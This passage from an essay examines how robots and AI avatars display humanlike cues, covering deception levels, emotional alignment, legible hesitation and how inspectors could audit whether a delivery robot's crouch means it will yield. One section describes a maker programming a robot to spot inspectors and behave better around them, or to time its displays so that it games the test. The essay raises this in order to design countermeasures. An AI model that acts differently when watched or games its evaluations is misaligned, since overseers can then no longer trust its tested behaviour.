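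This argument is legal and ethical, and the Dutch experiments show that information can change trust, but the argument does give a good reason not to leave everything to the user. Berzuk and colleagues compare robot makers to businesses that serve alcohol, which owe their customers some protection because they profit from a risk they help to create. They accept that a social robot always involves some pretence, but recommend making the pretence as transparent as possible and perhaps confining it to matters with little bearing on the user's decision. By that standard, the kettle-selling robot could pretend to have a favourite colour, but not to be indifferent to which kettle the customer bought.

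Repeatedly disclosing that a chatbot isn't human may do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo about the reminders that some laws on companion chatbots require. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know this, and that many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or tell their classmates. A reminder could make a lonely person feel lonelier, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They have not shown that reminders cause this, and they think reminders may be useful in less emotional conversations. Their argument doesn't apply to a single notice on a shop's avatar, since most customers are there to buy something.

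### How humanlike should a machine claim to be?

A designer can also limit the display itself. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) classifies machines by what they claim about themselves. A machine claims agency if it presents itself as pursuing its own goals, and selfhood if it also presents itself as having feelings or a lasting identity.

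| Level | What the machine claims | Example | Where it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing humanlike | A silent robot vacuum | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1: transparent | Humanlike looks or manners, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | Most applications |
| 2: implicit | Agency, without correcting people who read more into it | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | Coaching or teaching, if there is a strong reason |
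| 3: explicit | Selfhood | "I will miss you if you die" | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

One proposal is that users should consent at every level, through a conversation about who is involved, what the machine is for, how it may try to influence them and what could go wrong.

An experiment they discuss supports their choice of Level 1 as the standard for most applications. A NAO robot tried to influence people's estimates of how many jelly beans were in a jar, either by reporting a count from its computer vision system or by saying that it would be happy if they used its guess. The appeal to its happiness was significantly more persuasive, although a robot's happiness is no evidence of the number of beans. A Level 1 rule would remove that influence without removing any information.

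The same rule may have greater drawbacks in a classroom. Babel and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether a robot that keeps denying its agency can work as a tutor or companion. The Dutch children's ratings are mildly reassuring, because closeness and trust were well above the middle of the scale even after fourteen interruptions. But nobody measured whether those children would have learned more from a robot they believed was alive.

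A bigger weakness is that a machine can change level by saying one sentence. Under this scheme, a robot vacuum that says "I love to vacuum!" is at Level 3, and adding that it is a robot and can't really love things brings it back to Level 1, though its owner may feel much the same about it. The levels also don't depend on what the machine does next. A delivery robot that crouched and said it was just a machine would be at Level 1 whether it then gave way or pushed past. Transparent humanlikeness is a sensible default for claims about feelings, but it doesn't make a deference signal informative.

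Removing humanlike cues might also reduce a machine's effect on people's relationships. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people talked to a chatbot daily for 21 days, and those who saw it as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had affected their relationships with family and friends. However, people who wanted more social contact were also more likely to see it as humanlike, so they might have responded the same way to a much plainer chatbot.

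### Emotions that fit the machine

Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, propose that AI systems should evoke emotions in users that fit the systems' capacities and moral status (how much they matter for their own sake). People overshoot if they feel for a mere tool as they would for a friend, and undershoot if they feel nothing for a system that can suffer. They can also mistake one state for another, as they might if a company made an exhausted digital assistant sound delighted to work all weekend.

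Disclosure doesn't guarantee that users' emotional reactions will fit what the machine is. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a machine with an expressive face, labeled "I am not sentient". A user could believe the label and still feel sorry for the machine. They also imagine a being with human feelings inside a plain box that can only print "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N". If AI systems ever have feelings, a strict ban on emotional displays would stop them from showing those feelings.

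*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that nobody can follow this policy without being reasonably confident about a system's moral standing. While that standing is uncertain, it advises designers to avoid interfaces that encourage people to infer sentience. Schwitzgebel and Sebo had considered this difficulty, and they suggest training models to explain the uncertainty when people ask, and giving more features such as faces and voices to systems that are more likely to matter morally. The second suggestion would be hard to apply, because experts disagree about the probabilities and a company could cite that disagreement to justify a more appealing face.

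They make an exception for fiction and role-play, as long as people's ordinary attitudes return afterwards. They also suggest that governments might let adults buy emotionally misleading systems with clear labels but ban their sale to children. None of this would help much in the hospital corridor, because a patient could feel the right amount of sympathy for a robot and still be wrong about whether it will stop.

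### Movements that report a real state

A more direct approach is to make the display depend on whatever people want to know. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) calls a robot's movements legible if they clearly express what it intends to do. For example, the volume of the Magabot's and Giraff's engine noise changed with the robot's speed, which helped people predict when it would stop.

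Uncertainty is harder to show. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) designed movements for a robot arm by separating motion towards a target from motion around it. A hand moving at 10 centimetres per second, at 60 degrees to the line to a cup, approaches the cup at 5 centimetres per second and moves sideways at about 8.7. They treat progress towards the target as commitment and motion spent on looking and checking as vigilance, each on a scale from −1 to 1. With commitment listed first, confidence is (1, −1), a direct approach with little checking. Curiosity is (1, 1), fear is (−1, 1), inactivity is (−1, −1), and hesitance lies near (0, 0), where the arm wavers between approach and retreat.

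In videos of these movements, viewers picked the intended state more often than any other. This shows that people can recognise the states, but the viewers had no task in which to use the information. According to Bector and colleagues, the requirements for industrial robots in ISO 10218-2:2025 cover speed, distance and contact force but don't specify how a robot should communicate its intentions or confidence.

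Some evidence suggests that such displays are useful. Bector and colleagues describe experiments in which Moon and colleagues had a robot arm copy the way people hesitate when they reach for the same object. When the arm stopped and yielded, it was easier to settle who went first. Van den Brule and colleagues found that people formed more appropriate expectations of a robot that gave a warning signal before performing badly. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) reports a similar result by Hough and Schlangen, whose observers judged a robot's uncertainty more reliably when its actions were designed to show it.

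A company also can't assume that pedestrians will stop to find out what a robot is uncertain about. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, sent a robot resembling a delivery robot into three public places over nine days and staged moments when it got stuck at a confusing obstacle. Two lenses then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture with the obstacle highlighted and a request for help. Most people walked past. The researchers added a flagpole that waved and nodded, but it didn't significantly increase engagement. They had hidden the information deliberately, hoping to make people curious without making them feel obliged to help, so a plainer sign might have done better.

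A display can also report one state truthfully while suggesting another. In *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026), 18 people talked in virtual reality to an avatar that played a childhood friend in a café. During the two seconds or so that its language model took to reply, the avatar did nothing special, said something like "hmm", showed a loading symbol above its head, or made a gesture such as tapping its fingers. The symbol and the gestures both appeared while the software was preparing a reply, so they were about equally informative about the delay. But people rated the gesturing avatar as more alive (4.22 against 3.39 out of 5) and more humanlike (3.83 against 3.00) than the one with the symbol, and agreed more that the display made the wait feel shorter.

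Arora and colleagues advise designers to "Hide the System, Reveal the Character". This is reasonable for an avatar playing a friend in a café. But an avatar that taps its fingers during a delay seems to be weighing up the question, even if the delay comes from a slow internet connection. A patient could take the pause as evidence that the avatar had thought carefully about their symptoms.

Makers also have reasons to hide uncertainty. In recent research that Bector and colleagues cite, people associated a hesitant robot arm with less competence and a lower chance of success. Zhou and colleagues changed how confident a robot looked by altering only the timing of its movement along the same path, so a maker could easily program a robot to look more confident than its measurements justify.

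A display that depends on a measurement can still mislead people if the measurement is inaccurate. For example, a robot might hesitate whenever it estimates a less than 70% chance that it has identified an object correctly. If it is right only half of the time when it estimates 90%, it will reach for many wrong objects without hesitating. In the hospital, designers could have the planner trigger the crouch after deciding to yield, and prevent the robot from speeding up until it stood again. Somebody would still have to check that the robot yielded in practice.

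### Counting crouches

An inspector could watch two models of delivery robot, each in 100 encounters with the lowered posture and 100 without it. Before starting, the inspector would define giving way as stopping or moving aside before the person has to slow down.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Gave way with the lowered posture | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Gave way without it | 78 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
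| Difference | 2 points | 75 points |
| Factor by which a crouch multiplies the odds of yielding | 1.06 | 14 |

The last row uses the method from the first section. The second model gave way in 115 of its 200 encounters and did not in the other 85, so the odds of its giving way were 1.35 to 1. When it crouched, the odds were 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and dividing 19 by 1.35 gives about 14. A pedestrian therefore learns a great deal from seeing the second model crouch, but almost nothing from seeing the first do so.

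With 200 encounters, the inspector can't be sure that the first model's crouch is uninformative, because the 2-point difference has a 95% interval from about −9 to 13 points. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take around 3,200 encounters with each posture. The second model's result is already clear, with an interval from 66 to 84 points.

A robot with an informative crouch may still give way less often than one whose crouch is uninformative. The first model gave way 158 times and the second only 115, so a hospital might reasonably prefer the first and remove its crouch. If a third model gave way in 30 encounters with the posture and 5 without it, its crouch would also be informative, but 70% of the people who relied on it would be wrong. The hospital should therefore set a minimum for how often a crouching robot yields, as well as for the difference between postures.

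The inspector also has to compare similar encounters. Suppose a robot always crouches in wide corridors and never in narrow ones, and gives way 95% of the time in wide corridors and 20% in narrow ones. It would get the same scores as the second model, but a pedestrian who could see the corridor's width would learn nothing more from the crouch.

The same method works for an avatar. Testers could tell the pharmacy's avatar that they wanted the plain pack, then count how often it stopped recommending the premium one when it lowered its eyes and when it didn't. Advice takes longer to audit because somebody has to establish which answers were right.

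### Who does the counting, and how a maker could cheat

The maker could run the audit most cheaply, but it also has the strongest motive to pass. A hospital sees far more encounters than any laboratory, but if it relies on the robot's own logs, it also relies on the maker's definition of giving way. A workable arrangement would be for the maker to pay an independent laboratory that uses its own cameras. The hospital or a regulator would choose the laboratory, because makers would tend to pick a lenient one.

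A maker could still cheat by having the robot recognise inspectors and behave better around them. Unannounced tests in working corridors, with inspectors dressed as visitors, would make this harder. The maker could also release a software update after the test that makes the robot less likely to yield when it crouches, so a certificate should apply only to the version the laboratory tested.

A maker could game the test more subtly by having the robot crouch only after it had stopped. The robot would score almost perfectly, but its crouch would come too late to help anyone decide whether to keep walking. The laboratory should therefore record the robot's posture when a pedestrian has to choose. A maker might also keep the crouch honest but add a friendly, unaudited "after you". To prevent this, the test would have to cover every display that the maker expects people to read as yielding.

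### What care and teaching could lose

Strict limits could remove displays that help people. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a case in which an autistic child spent about 15 minutes with a NAO robot. The child showed fewer autism-related behaviours than in class and made more eye contact with the robot than with the teacher. One child's short session is weak evidence, and the robot's novelty may explain part of the difference. The researchers who ran the session also worried that a child might come to prefer robots to people. Still, a rule that limited the robot to speech might remove whatever held the child's attention.

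Taking warmth away can hurt people who are already attached to it. In 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its characters from having erotic conversations. Users were so upset that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for people whose relationships began before the change. A rule for new products could avoid some of this distress, but changes to existing products would need a gradual transition and human support.

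Designers can often keep a warm manner without making false claims. Babel and colleagues suggest that a robot might be justified in telling a chemotherapy patient that it would be very upset if they didn't take their medication. The robot could instead gently explain why the next dose matters and offer to call a nurse. The patient might find this less persuasive, and a hospital could test whether that's true before allowing the robot to say it would be upset.

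A simple rule would require an avatar that sells things to show the same warmth for every option. If the pharmacy's avatar also smiled and lowered its eyes for the plain pack, customers could still enjoy its manner, but the smile would no longer favour the more expensive product. An auditor could check this by comparing recordings of the two offers. Constant warmth could still make people trust bad advice, so the auditor would also have to check what the avatar told customers about iron.
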